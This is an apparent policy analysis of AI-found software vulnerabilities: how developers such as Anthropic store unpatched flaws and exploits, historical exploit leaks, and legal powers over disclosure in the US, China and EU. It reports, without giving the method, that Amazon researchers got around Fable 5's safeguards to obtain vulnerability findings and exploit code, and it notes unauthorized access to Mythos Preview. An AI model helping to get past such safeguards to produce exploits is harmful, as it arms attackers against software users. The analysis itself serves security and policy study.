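Even if the number of flaws is limited, they will take a long time to fix at the present pace, and programmers add new ones whenever they change the code. A well-staffed project such as Firefox can probably fix all the flaws that cheap models can find. In a project with two volunteers, AI may for now increase the number of known flaws much faster than it reduces the number that attackers can use.

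An agency has the best case for keeping a flaw secret when the flaw is hard to find and the program has many others. Even then, it should reconsider that decision whenever a stronger AI model comes out, without waiting for the VEP's yearly review.

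## Whether a store of unpatched flaws can be kept safe

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, the journalist Kelsey Piper pointed out that a private company now had powerful exploits for "almost every software project you've heard of". Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* quoted her remark and added that the incentive to steal the model had increased. Even if a developer never misuses the flaws it finds, a thief could steal its findings and use them without having to rediscover the flaws.

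### What developers hold

Piper exaggerated only slightly. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, on the day of the launch, that Anthropic had working exploits for unpatched flaws in every major web browser and most major operating systems. One exploit was a web page that let an attacker alter the core of the operating system on the computer of anyone who opened it. But the model often failed to turn a flaw into an attack. In a test on about a thousand open-source projects, it caused 595 crashes of the two mildest kinds and took full control of only ten targets. It also found flaws in the Linux kernel that an attacker could trigger over a network, but the model could not exploit any of them.

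By November 2026 Anthropic's store consisted of:

- **Reports it has not sent.** These include up to about 4,100 findings that outside firms have confirmed. There are also roughly 28,000 candidates that nobody has checked or sent.
- **Reports it has sent about flaws that remain unfixed.** Anthropic's dashboard implies about 4,460 of these.
- **Working exploits.** Anthropic publishes no total. OpenAI's scan of the Linux kernel alone produced 948.
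- **The model.** Anyone who can use it can search the same programs again.

Other people have copies of parts of this store. Anthropic's six outside security firms have the findings they check, and each maintainer has the reports about their own project. The companies in Project Glasswing have thousands of their own findings.

### Why deleting the files is not enough

Anthropic could delete each exploit after sending its report. This would leave fewer files for an intruder to find, but someone with access to the model could ask it to find the flaw and build the exploit again. Carlini and colleagues describe a simple procedure in which they give the model a program's source code and a paragraph that amounts to "Please find a security vulnerability in this program." They assign each copy of the model a different file to keep many copies from finding the same bug.

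Anthropic's records also suggest that its models find the same flaws repeatedly. In November Anthropic lowered three of its public totals, mainly because many of its reported findings duplicated its other findings.

Repeating a search is cheap. The search that found the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw took about a thousand runs and cost less than $20,000, and the successful run cost less than $50. If only one of those runs found the flaw, and each new run has the same one-in-a-thousand chance, someone who had lost the report would need about 3,000 runs, costing up to $60,000, for a 95% chance of finding the flaw again. Someone who remembered which file contained it would need far fewer runs.

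The model is therefore worth stealing too. Someone who steals a login can use the model until the company notices and cuts off access, but someone who copies its weights can run it on their own computers indefinitely, without the company seeing what they search for. The weights are the numbers that determine how the model behaves.

Even if Anthropic guarded Mythos perfectly, other models could find some of the same flaws, so restricting Mythos "only buys time", as Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* argues. According to Aspen Digital, a researcher has already found new vulnerabilities with Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download.

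This makes a stolen list of easily found flaws less valuable, since the thief could have found many of them anyway. But a list still saves a thief a lot of work if its false alarms have been removed and the remaining flaws ranked by severity. It may also be the only way a thief could learn of the hardest-to-find flaws this year. Only patching the flaws makes both the list and the model less useful to attackers.

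### What agencies and their suppliers have lost

The most damaging known loss is EternalBlue, an NSA exploit for a flaw in Windows network file sharing. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing the agency's tools in August 2016 and released EternalBlue in April 2017. Nobody has publicly established how the group got the tools. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos*, says that two of the most damaging attacks in recent history used the leaked code, and cites the case as a warning about who might end up with AI hacking tools.

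WannaCry, a worm that locked people's files and demanded payment, infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries in May 2017. It disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England. NotPetya followed in June, targeting Ukraine but spreading to companies around the world. A White House assessment put the damage at more than $10 billion.

According to The Washington Post, the NSA had used EternalBlue for more than five years and warned Microsoft only after learning that the exploit had been stolen. Microsoft released a patch in March, a month before the Shadow Brokers published the exploit, so WannaCry harmed machines whose owners had not installed a two-month-old update. If the NSA had told Microsoft several years earlier, far fewer machines would probably have been vulnerable when the exploit leaked.

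The CIA's loss became public in March 2017, when WikiLeaks began publishing Vault 7, a set of documents describing the agency's tools for breaking into phones, computers and televisions. Joshua Schulte, a programmer who had helped build such tools, had copied the data from an internal network the year before. A CIA task force later estimated that he took between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. It found that staff shared administrator passwords and had not separated most of the sensitive tools from one another. It also admitted that if a foreign state had taken the data and not published it, the CIA might still not have known about the loss.

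Vault 7 seems to have done less harm to the public than EternalBlue, partly because WikiLeaks held back most of the attack code. Even so, when Cisco examined the leaked documents, it found a flaw in more than 300 models of its network switches and took about seven weeks to release a fix.

Companies that sell exploits to governments have the same problem. Peter Williams was general manager of Trenchant, a unit of the defence contractor L3Harris that develops exploits for the United States and its allies. The Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty* says that between 2022 and 2025 he used his authorized access to the company's secure network to steal at least eight exploit components. He sold them to a Russian broker under written contracts that included payments for later support.

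Williams pleaded guilty in October 2025. The sentence was 87 months in prison, and Williams had earned $1.3 million (CyberScoop, *Ex-L3Harris executive sentenced to 87 months in prison for selling zero-day exploits*). Details read out in court pointed to a broker called Operation Zero as the buyer, which claims to resell exploits to buyers outside NATO, including the Russian government (Lawfare). The US Treasury says the broker sold the stolen tools on to at least one unauthorized user (MeriTalk). Prosecutors believe attackers probably used the tools against many people, but they have named no victims. The $35 million loss they cite is the contractor's and excludes any harm to those people.

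An exploit can spread to several groups after it leaves its first owner. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) traces a kit of 23 iPhone exploits that a surveillance company's customer was using in February 2025. That summer, suspected Russian spies used it against visitors to Ukrainian websites. By the end of the year, criminals operating from China had put it on fake financial websites to steal cryptocurrency. Researchers think the kit may have begun as an American hacking tool, according to Nextgov's *Potential US-built hacking tools obtained by foreign spies and cybercriminals, research says* (2026). Google says it is unclear how the kit spread, so the case is stronger evidence of a second-hand market than of theft from the US government.

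Apple had fixed at least the main flaws in the kit before Google found them in use. Coruna could attack phones running software from as far back as 2019, but not the latest version. As with EternalBlue, people who did not update stayed exposed to a tool originally built for careful, selective use.

### Leaks through early sharing

Microsoft tells some security companies about flaws before it publishes patches, so they can prepare defences. In May 2025 a researcher demonstrated an attack on SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents within an organization, at the Pwn2Own contest in Berlin. Microsoft planned to release the patch on July 8. Dustin Childs, whose employer runs the contest, said members of Microsoft's partner program received information on June 24, July 3 and July 7. Microsoft later dated the first attempted attacks to July 7.

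Bloomberg reported that Microsoft was investigating whether a partner had leaked details of the flaws. Microsoft blamed three groups based in China for attacks, and the victims included the US agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. The timing is suspicious but does not prove a leak, because the attackers might have found the flaws themselves. The July 8 patch was also incomplete, and the largest wave of attacks got around it, so a leak would explain only part of the harm.

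Microsoft had reason to worry about its partners. In 2012 it expelled a Chinese firm from the program for leaking details of a Windows flaw. After the SharePoint attacks, it stopped sending sample attack code to members in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government.

A handful of people in a private chat group gained unauthorized access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it and had been using it since, according to a Bloomberg report summarized in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's online address with the help of information about Anthropic's habits that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up.

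The group reportedly did not use the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating access through a supplier's systems, according to The Next Web. Nobody has reported that the group saw Anthropic's list of flaws or copied the model's weights. But its members could have used the model to compile their own list, and Anthropic appears to have learned of the access from journalists.

David Lindner, security chief at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. He also said that if a chat group could get the model, China must already have it. His claim about China is speculation, but it would be unwise to plan on the assumption that China doesn't have it.

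A simple calculation supports Lindner's point about numbers. If each organization that knows of a flaw has a chance *p* of leaking it during a given period, and the leaks are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* organizations does so is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

Suppose each organization that knows about a flaw has a 2% chance of a leak in a year. The chance of at least one leak is then 2% with one organization, about 18% with ten and about 64% with fifty. If the fifty know for only two weeks, it falls to about 4%. The 2% is only an illustration, and the risk may well be higher just before a patch, when people are preparing for it. Still, the result supports the lesson of the PHP leak, that the period in which many organizations know about an unpatched flaw should be short.

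### Company, agency and clearinghouse stores

The three main places where flaws might accumulate would give a thief different things.

| | AI developer | Intelligence agency | Central clearinghouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What it holds** | Thousands of reports, mostly about open-source software, and some exploits | An unknown number of flaws, with exploits that are ready to use | Reports from many finders about many vendors' products |
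| **How long it holds a flaw** | Until the maintainer fixes it, which can take months | For as long as the flaw is useful, sometimes years | Until the vendor fixes it, plus any wait for an analyst |
| **Who can see it** | Staff and outside security firms | Staff and contractors with security clearances | Officials and coordinators, and perhaps infrastructure operators |
| **Publicly known losses** | Unauthorized use of a model, but no reported theft of flaws | EternalBlue and Vault 7 | None reported from Gold Eagle |

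The last row does not show that companies are safer than agencies. AI developers have held large numbers of flaws for less than a year, while the NSA and CIA had been collecting them for much longer before their losses. Some of the earlier thefts also took years to become known.

Katie Moussouris of Luta Security is most worried about centralizing unpatched flaws, which she told Cybersecurity Dive creates "a juicy target for adversaries", who would otherwise have to hack more than a thousand separate projects and companies. She was talking about VINCE, the website that handles reports for Gold Eagle, but her argument applies to any central store of unpatched flaws.

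The government's record gives this concern some support. In January 2024 an intruder used flaws in a remote-access product to get into a system at CISA, an agency that warns others about such flaws and helps run Gold Eagle. CISA found no evidence that the intruder had taken any data, but the system held security assessments of chemical plants.

A developer such as Anthropic would keep its own copies of the flaws it submitted to a clearinghouse, so the clearinghouse would create a second large collection. It could limit the added risk by storing only flaws that need a national response and leaving the technical details with the finder and the vendor. Officials warning hospitals often need to know which product is affected and how to protect it, but they don't need a working exploit.

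Giving flaws to an intelligence agency is probably riskier per flaw. The agency would turn the report into a reliable exploit and keep it secret from the vendor. If the exploit leaked, the vendor could start on a patch only after attackers had it. Microsoft was fortunate that the NSA warned it before EternalBlue was published, because an agency can't give such a warning if it doesn't notice the theft.

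A developer that withholds a flaw on its own has a similar problem, without the intelligence benefit. Each month of delay gives a thief another month to steal it. If someone steals an unreported flaw, the vendor will probably learn of it only from an attack.

### The store that ordinary disclosure creates

Flaws reported to vendors at once still need secure storage, because the vendor has to keep each report secret while its engineers work on the patch. In 2015 Mozilla disclosed that someone had broken into a privileged account on its bug tracker. The account's owner had used the same password on another website. The intruder had read about 185 private reports, 53 of which described severe flaws, and Mozilla believed the intruder had used one of them to attack Firefox users. Reuters reported in 2017 that hackers had entered Microsoft's internal database of unfixed flaws in 2013 and that Microsoft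 had not told the public.

Most of these stores are small. Anthropic has fewer than seven unfixed reports for each project it has contacted, so an attacker who breaks into one maintainer's email gets a few flaws in one program. For everyone else, that is much better than the theft of a list of thousands.

Maintainers' records are partly concentrated on GitHub, where many projects discuss private reports. Of the 733 identifiers issued for Anthropic's findings by November, 503 were GitHub advisories. Someone who got into GitHub's private advisories could read reports of unfixed flaws in many projects without breaching either Anthropic or the government.

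A vendor needs the details of a flaw to write a patch, and the risk of storing them falls as users install it. A store of unreported flaws carries much the same risk but does not help to get the flaws fixed.

### Safeguards on offer

Shorter holding times reduce the size of the store. In a steady state, its size equals the number of flaws that arrive each week multiplied by the average number of weeks each one stays. At Anthropic's recent rate of about 150 reports a week, about 640 flaws would be unfixed at any time if each repair took 30 days, and about 1,900 if each took 90. The actual number is much higher because many repairs take longer than 90 days.

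A thief who stays inside the organization for three years, as Williams did, sees every flaw added to the store in that time. Quick repairs still help, because attackers can then use each stolen flaw for weeks instead of years.

A developer can also avoid keeping exploits. It often has a good reason to build one, because an exploit shows how serious a flaw is. Carlini and colleagues thought standard protections might block attacks on a flaw in FreeBSD until the model built one that worked. But once the maintainer has confirmed the flaw, the developer rarely needs to keep the exploit.

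Anthropic's system of hashes would let it delete the code that demonstrates an attack and still prove later that the rest of the record was unchanged. The text behind each hash describes the flaw and gives the steps to reproduce it, but includes only a hash of the code. Anthropic does have to keep the reproduction steps until it publishes them, and these would help a thief nearly as much as the code.

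Splitting access limits what one person can take. Anthropic could give each outside firm only the findings it is checking and require two people to approve any bulk download. If it divided the reviewed findings evenly among the six firms, a thief at one of them would see about 1,060. These limits would have made Williams's thefts harder, though as a general manager he might have found a reason to request approval. They also slow urgent work, so most developers would probably want an exception for flaws that attackers are already using.

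Protecting a store of flaws is a different task from protecting a model's weights. When Anthropic strengthened its security in May 2025, it limited how quickly data can leave the computers that hold the weights. Weights fill very large files, so the limit gives staff time to notice a theft. A report about a flaw may be only a few pages long, so the limit does little to protect it. Anthropic also said that the new measures were not designed to stop sophisticated insiders or the most capable states, which are the thieves most likely to want zero-days.

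Anthropic's disclosure policy covers when the company reports and publishes flaws. It does not mention how the company guards its store, who may read it or when it deletes exploits. Carlini and colleagues say they search for flaws in isolated containers without an internet connection, and work on closed-source products entirely offline. These precautions reduce the chance that the model attacks a real system during a search, but they do not show how Anthropic protects the results afterwards.

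The public hashes do not show who has opened a record or whether someone has copied it. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that a hash alone does not even prove that the file behind it contains anything.

An outside auditor could check much more, including access logs, the age of unsent reports and whether staff delete exploits on schedule. Even a good audit cannot prove that no copy exists elsewhere, as the CIA's experience shows. A developer could improve its chances of noticing a theft by planting a few false reports among the real ones, each describing an attack that works only on a server the developer monitors. If anyone tried the attack, the developer would know that somebody had read the store, and it could warn the vendors before the thief used the rest.

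## What governments can require of AI developers

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report flaws under policies that they wrote and can change. No US law appears to require an AI developer to tell the government about a flaw in someone else's software, and none expressly lets the government forbid the developer from telling the vendor. To impose either requirement, an official would have to interpret broadly a law that Congress passed for another purpose, or pressure the company in some other way. A Chinese rule already gives the government early knowledge of flaws, and a narrower European rule applies from September 2026.

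### Reporting duties that come close

A 2022 US law directs the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to require critical infrastructure companies to report serious cyberattacks within 72 hours. It doesn't require a developer to report a flaw that nobody has used in an attack. California's 2025 law on frontier AI covers dangerous incidents involving a developer's own models, not the flaws those models find in other software.

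President Biden's 2023 order on AI came closest to requiring developers to report the vulnerabilities they find. It required developers of the largest models to give the government the results of their safety tests, including tests of whether a model could find vulnerabilities and build exploits. Officials would have learned how good a model was at finding flaws, but not necessarily which flaws it had found. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the 2026 order that created Gold Eagle leaves reporting voluntary.

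More rules may be coming. In June *Policy Pulse* wrote that the national cyber director's office was building a framework for disclosing sensitive AI-generated findings that could be used for both attack and defence. There seems to be no published version, so it is unclear whether the framework will cover software flaws or be mandatory.

### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, at the start of the Korean War, to let the president direct parts of industry for national defence. The government regularly uses it to put its own orders ahead of other customers', including orders for software. According to Lawfare, another part of the act goes much further, letting the president "allocate materials, services, and facilities" and make companies accept contracts. The government used the allocation power during that war to ration aluminium and copper.

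In February 2026, Pentagon head Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to get Anthropic's models on the military's terms. The Associated Press' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* reported that some experts thought this would be unprecedented. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, pointed out that whether it would be legal depends entirely on what the government demands.

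If the government ordered Anthropic to accept a paid contract to scan a program for the NSA, the work would look like a service, which the Defense Production Act covers. An order to hand over flaws that Anthropic had already found fits the act less well, because a list of flaws isn't obviously a material, a service or a facility. The government might have a stronger case under the act's separate power to collect information, which Biden's executive order on AI relied on, but that power covers only information needed to carry out the act. An order not to tell a vendor about a flaw in its software would be the hardest to justify. No court has tested these readings.

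The closest published analysis, in Lawfare, examines whether the president could make companies submit new models for government vetting. It concludes that the Defense Production Act is an unlikely legal basis, and that using the International Emergency Economic Powers Act or the Communications Act would require interpretations that courts would probably reject. Requiring AI developers to hand over flaws they find in other companies' software would be at least as novel.

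### Export controls

The Commerce Department can require a licence before a company sends certain technology abroad. Under its "deemed export" rule, showing the technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as sending it abroad. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warns that when the government requires such a licence for an AI model, the rule can apply to foreign employees and contractors who use the model only indirectly.

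Ordinary vulnerability reports are exempt. When the department proposed controls on hacking tools in 2015, security researchers complained that they might need a licence to tell a foreign company about a bug in its product. The final rules, in force since 2022, exclude vulnerability disclosure from the controls on technology for building such tools. The exclusion covers reports to the people responsible for fixing a flaw, so Anthropic doesn't need a licence under those rules to send a report to Samsung.

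The department could try to override the exemption with a special order about a particular flaw, but nobody has tested whether it has the authority to do so. In theory the order would restrict only disclosure to foreigners, but Microsoft and the Linux kernel project have engineers of many nationalities, so it could also stop a report to an American vendor. Export rules generally do not cover published information, so the order might also have the absurd result that a developer barred from warning the vendor privately could still publish the flaw.

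### Surveillance orders and secrecy

Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, a special court can order a company to give the technical help needed to monitor a particular target, and to keep that help secret. An order might require Anthropic to turn over a suspect's conversations with Claude. It is much less clear whether the court could demand details of a flaw in another company's phone, or stop Anthropic from reporting one it already knew about. There is no public ruling on this, but the court works largely in secret, so outsiders can't be sure whether anyone has sought such an order.

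A dispute in 2016 came close to settling how much engineering help a court can demand. The FBI wanted Apple to write software that would help it unlock the phone of a dead attacker in San Bernardino, California, and a judge ordered Apple to do so under a 1789 law. Apple refused, and a judge in New York rejected a similar request. The FBI then paid someone else for a way into the San Bernardino phone and dropped the case. It later said it could not submit the method to the VEP because it had not bought the technical details. An AI developer that finds a flaw in a phone has even less connection with the suspect than Apple, which made the phone.

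Officials cannot simply classify a developer's finding either. The government may classify only information that it owns, produces or controls, which excludes a flaw that Anthropic found with its own model for its own purposes.

A developer can sign away freedom that the government would struggle to take by order. If Anthropic scans a program for an agency, the contract can make the results government property and forbid Anthropic from sharing them. Employees with security clearances also sign agreements that courts enforce strictly. In 1980 the Supreme Court made a former CIA officer give up the profits from a book published without the agency's approval, although the government did not claim that the book contained any secrets. To avoid signing away its freedom by accident, a developer could insist on a clause that lets it report anything it finds in its own work, even if the agency has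 found the same flaw.

### First Amendment limits

A report to a vendor is almost certainly speech, and American courts are very reluctant to let the government forbid speech in advance. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.

Judges have been less consistent about technical information. In 1979 a judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after others published similar material. In 2008 Boston's transit authority obtained an order that stopped three MIT students from presenting flaws in its ticketing system at a hacking conference. Ten days later another judge refused to extend the order, but by then the conference was over. A developer with a strong case could likewise be barred from publishing for several weeks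 before it won, which would give an agency that wanted to use the flaw a long time to do so.

The government would probably compare disclosing a flaw in the power grid's software to publishing the bomb article. But the developer wants to tell only the company that can fix the flaw, not the public, as the magazine did. The government would have a better argument against publishing exploit code, because courts treat code partly as a working tool and protect it less than ordinary speech.

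Courts do allow some gag orders. In 2017 a federal appeals court upheld the rules that stop companies from revealing that they received a national security letter, which the FBI uses to demand customer records. By analogy, the government might be able to stop Anthropic from revealing the NSA's interest in a flaw, while Anthropic remained free to report the flaw.

A duty to tell the government would be easier to defend, since companies already have to file many reports. Congress could probably require developers to notify CISA whenever they notify a vendor. If the law also delayed notice to the vendor, it would restrict speech, and the government would have to justify every day of the delay.

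### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the government put heavy pressure on Anthropic in two disputes, then signed a voluntary agreement with it and five other companies. Neither the disputes nor the agreement is known to have included a demand for vulnerabilities, but they show how the government can make it hard for an AI developer to refuse a demand even when no law requires it to comply.

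The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic would not allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). At a meeting on February 24, Hegseth gave the company until that Friday to agree.

Anthropic didn't agree, and in letters dated March 3 the Pentagon named it a supply-chain risk, which bars its products from defence work. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) describes this as the first such designation of an American company. The Pentagon relied on two laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. It filed both cases on March 9.

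The courts disagreed:

- **March 26.** A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the designation under one law, as Anthropic (2026) noted in its brief in the other case.
- **April 8.** The appeals court in Washington declined to pause the designation under the other law, though it accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer "some irreparable harm" (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026)).
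- **August 27.** The California judge, Rita Lin, ruled for Anthropic on all but one of its claims. Lin found that the Pentagon had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company through an "empty invocation of national security".
- **September 25.** The Washington court upheld the other designation by two votes to one, and said courts should defer more to the Pentagon on national security.

Anthropic therefore won one case but remained blacklisted because of the other. On October 13 it asked the full Washington court to rehear that case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

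The September ruling depended on what counts as a supply-chain risk. The law covers sabotage, malicious functions, data theft and other ways to "manipulate" a system. Anthropic argued that Congress had hostile states and similar actors in mind. The majority replied that a company's motives don't matter, and that "manipulate" can just mean to control skilfully. Judge Henderson objected that under this reading a contractor becomes a risk merely by enforcing contract terms that the Pentagon considers too restrictive. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by the technology trade group CCIA, makes the same objection and warns that the government could use the law to coerce suppliers.

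If the ruling stands, it could affect how an agency uses a developer's model to find flaws. If a developer sold the NSA a model on condition that the agency not use it to find exploits in commercial products, and then enforced that condition, it would be doing roughly what the majority treated as a risk. Refusing to hand over a list of flaws the developer had found itself would be further from the law's wording, because the list has nothing to do with how the product it sold behaves. No court has considered either case.

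### Eighteen days of export controls

On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of Glasswing partners. On June 12 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

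A report by Amazon researchers prompted the order. They had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to get the model to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tested could also write the exploit. By Anthropic's account, the order restricted an ability that people could easily get from other models.

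Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. On June 26 the government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day.

In the post that announced the end of the controls, Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its strongest models, set aside computing power for government research and take part in the clearinghouse that became Gold Eagle. It said these commitments combined existing work with new proposals. No public evidence shows that the government lifted the order in return for these commitments, although the timing raises that possibility. There is also no public evidence that officials asked for a list of flaws.

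OpenAI faced milder pressure that same month. Two White House offices asked it to limit its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it restricted the model to customers the government had approved, according to *Policy Pulse*. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) also reported the request.

The government imposed the controls ten days after the executive order on AI and security. According to the Federal Register text, the order rules out a compulsory licence for new models under only one of its sections, and it left Commerce's export powers unchanged. In April, Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* had argued that no government could have stopped Anthropic from releasing Mythos Preview widely. By June, the government thought it had found a way to do so. Anthropic complied and did not sue, so no court ruled on whether the government was right.

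*Policy Pulse* criticized the order because it had no published technical threshold and no visible way to appeal. Those gaps would matter even more if officials used the same threat to ask for early sight of a flaw. A company that loses revenue every day its main product is offline may not want to spend months in court proving it could have refused, and the public might never learn of the request.

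### The White House accord

On September 29, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists four layers of control for the strongest models. Companies should monitor what a model can do, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor, and have independent board members oversee the results. They should also make sure that models do not break into computer systems in unintended ways.

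The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices for AI safety.

The reported terms don't address whom a company tells about a flaw in other people's software. The outside auditors could still check whether a developer had reported every flaw it confirmed, but only if the companies included that task in the standards they set.

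### China's two-day rule

A Chinese regulation that took effect on September 1, 2021 requires companies to report flaws in their own products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about them. It encourages outside finders to report to the ministry but does not require them to. Outside finders may not publish details before a patch except in limited circumstances, or give unpublished details to foreigners other than the product's maker. As written, the regulation would let a Chinese AI developer that found a flaw in Windows report it to Microsoft without first telling the ministry.

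China's rule requires vendors to report a flaw to the government within two days of learning about it, which makes the rule less extreme than people often suggest. A US policy that told an agency about a flaw before the vendor knew would go further than the text of China's rule.

In practice, Chinese officials seem to expect more than the text requires. On November 24, 2021, an engineer at Alibaba privately reported the Log4j flaw, known as Log4Shell, to the American foundation that maintains Log4j. Chinese press reports said the ministry learned of it from someone else about two weeks later. The ministry suspended Alibaba's cloud business for six months from a partnership for sharing information about threats. Alibaba did not make Log4j, so it isn't clear that the two-day duty applied. The penalty was mild, but other Chinese companies would have learned from it that telling the maintainer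 was not enough.

There is some evidence that Chinese intelligence benefits from the reports. In 2022 Microsoft observed that Chinese state hackers were using more zero-days and thought the new regulation was a likely reason. In a 2023 report for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced how the ministry shares vendors' reports with other government bodies and found that the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian spy agency, could get them. Microsoft's observation is consistent with the agency using them, but Chinese hackers could have improved for other reasons, and no one has publicly traced a particular flaw from a vendor's compulsory report to an attack.

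Mosk looked for a tightening of Chinese disclosure after Anthropic launched Mythos Preview and found none. Chinese vendors published more of their own flaws, the share of records from outside organizations didn't change, and more independent researchers got credit for flaws in Chinese products than before. This is fairly good evidence that publication continued as usual. It can't show what the spy agency did with its early copies, because a flaw looks the same in a public database whether or not someone exploited it before publication.

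### Europe's rule for exploited flaws

From September 11, 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to report a flaw in their products if they have reliable evidence that attackers have used it. They must send a first warning within 24 hours, fuller information within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of having a fix. The reports go through a shared platform to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The platform was not yet formally running in late June, according to *Policy Pulse*.

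The law treats any company that sells software or hardware in the EU under its own name as a manufacturer, wherever it is based. Microsoft must report attacks on flaws in Windows, and Anthropic must do the same for software it sells in the EU. Neither has to report an unexploited flaw that its AI finds in someone else's program.

| | United States | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who must report** | Nobody, under any general law | Makers of network products | Manufacturers that sell in the EU |
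| **Which flaws** | None | Flaws in their own products | Flaws in their own products that attackers are using |
| **First deadline** | None | Two days | 24 hours |
| **Who receives the report** | CISA or Gold Eagle, if the finder chooses | Industry ministry | National response team and ENISA |
| **AI developer that finds an unexploited flaw in another company's product** | No duty | No clear duty, but officials punished Alibaba | No duty to tell the government |

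While the EU was drafting the law in 2023, more than 50 security experts warned in an open letter that even this narrow duty would tell dozens of government agencies about unpatched flaws. They wanted lawmakers to forbid agencies from using the reports for spying or attacks. The risk is smaller than under a rule for newly found flaws, because manufacturers only have to report flaws that at least one attacker already knows about. But other attackers may not know about them, and a national response team that works closely with its country's spies could tell the spies about a flaw they didn't know.

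The EU law will also make part of the vendor-first rule mandatory. From December 2027, a manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component of its product, including an open-source component, must report it to whoever makes or maintains that component. An AI developer would have to do this only for components of its own products, but those components probably include many of the libraries that Anthropic and OpenAI already scan.

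### How other countries would respond

After the SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stopped sending sample attack code to partners in countries with compulsory reporting. This is the closest precedent for how foreign companies would react if US developers told US agencies about vulnerabilities first. A Korean or German vendor could apply the same reasoning to Anthropic and refuse to let Claude scan its private code, or allow the scan only under a contract that bars Anthropic from telling any government before it tells the vendor.

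Open-source maintainers have fewer ways to object. They cannot stop anyone from scanning public code, and a project in Brazil is unlikely to reject a valid report because an American agency saw it first. But it might assume that an intelligence agency had already seen every private report from a US developer, and publish fixes immediately instead of waiting for an agreed date. The Linux kernel project already treats bugs found with AI as public because others can find the same bugs.

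Governments have dropped foreign suppliers over similar fears. Germany decided in 2014 to end a contract with the American telephone company Verizon after Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, revealed the scale of the agency's spying. In 2024 the United States banned sales of Kaspersky's antivirus software because the Russian government could make the company cooperate. Neither government had to show that the supplier had helped a spy agency against it. But American cloud companies kept growing abroad after Snowden's revelations, probably because many customers had no good alternative. Anthropic's foreign customers might also complain but stay, at least while its models are the strongest.

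The June export controls had already given those customers a reason to worry. An order from Washington cut off their access to Fable 5 overnight, and when Mythos 5 came back, selected US organizations got it first. Even before the order, foreign governments were seeking more from Anthropic. According to CEPA, a Washington think tank on European policy, Germany's information security office was in "active dialogue" with the company about Mythos, and the governor of the Bank of England pressed for access to protect banks. If the NSA got a list of flaws in software that British banks use, British officials would surely ask for the same list.

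Anthropic could not give every government first sight. If it told several about a flaw at once, more people could leak or exploit it. If it told only the United States and its closest allies, other countries could pass laws requiring developers on their territory to report to them first, and an American company with offices in India or France would then face conflicting orders.

The United States would also find it harder to object to China's rule. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which the Department of Homeland Security set up to study major incidents, worried in its 2022 review of Log4j that the two-day deadline would let the Chinese government exploit flaws before defenders could patch them. Other governments could raise the same objection to an American agency that got first sight of flaws.

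Supporters of first use can answer that China will keep its rule whatever the United States does, and they are probably right. American restraint is therefore a poor way to influence Beijing, but it could matter more to countries that have not yet decided what to demand from developers, especially US allies whose companies write and run much of the same software.

Early warnings to defensive agencies need not cause the same conflict. During the PHP repair, CISA and some foreign partners learned of the flaws at the same stage, after the maintainers had begun work on a fix. No government is known to have objected. A developer could offer that arrangement to any country with a competent response team, whereas it could promise to tell only one country's intelligence agency first.
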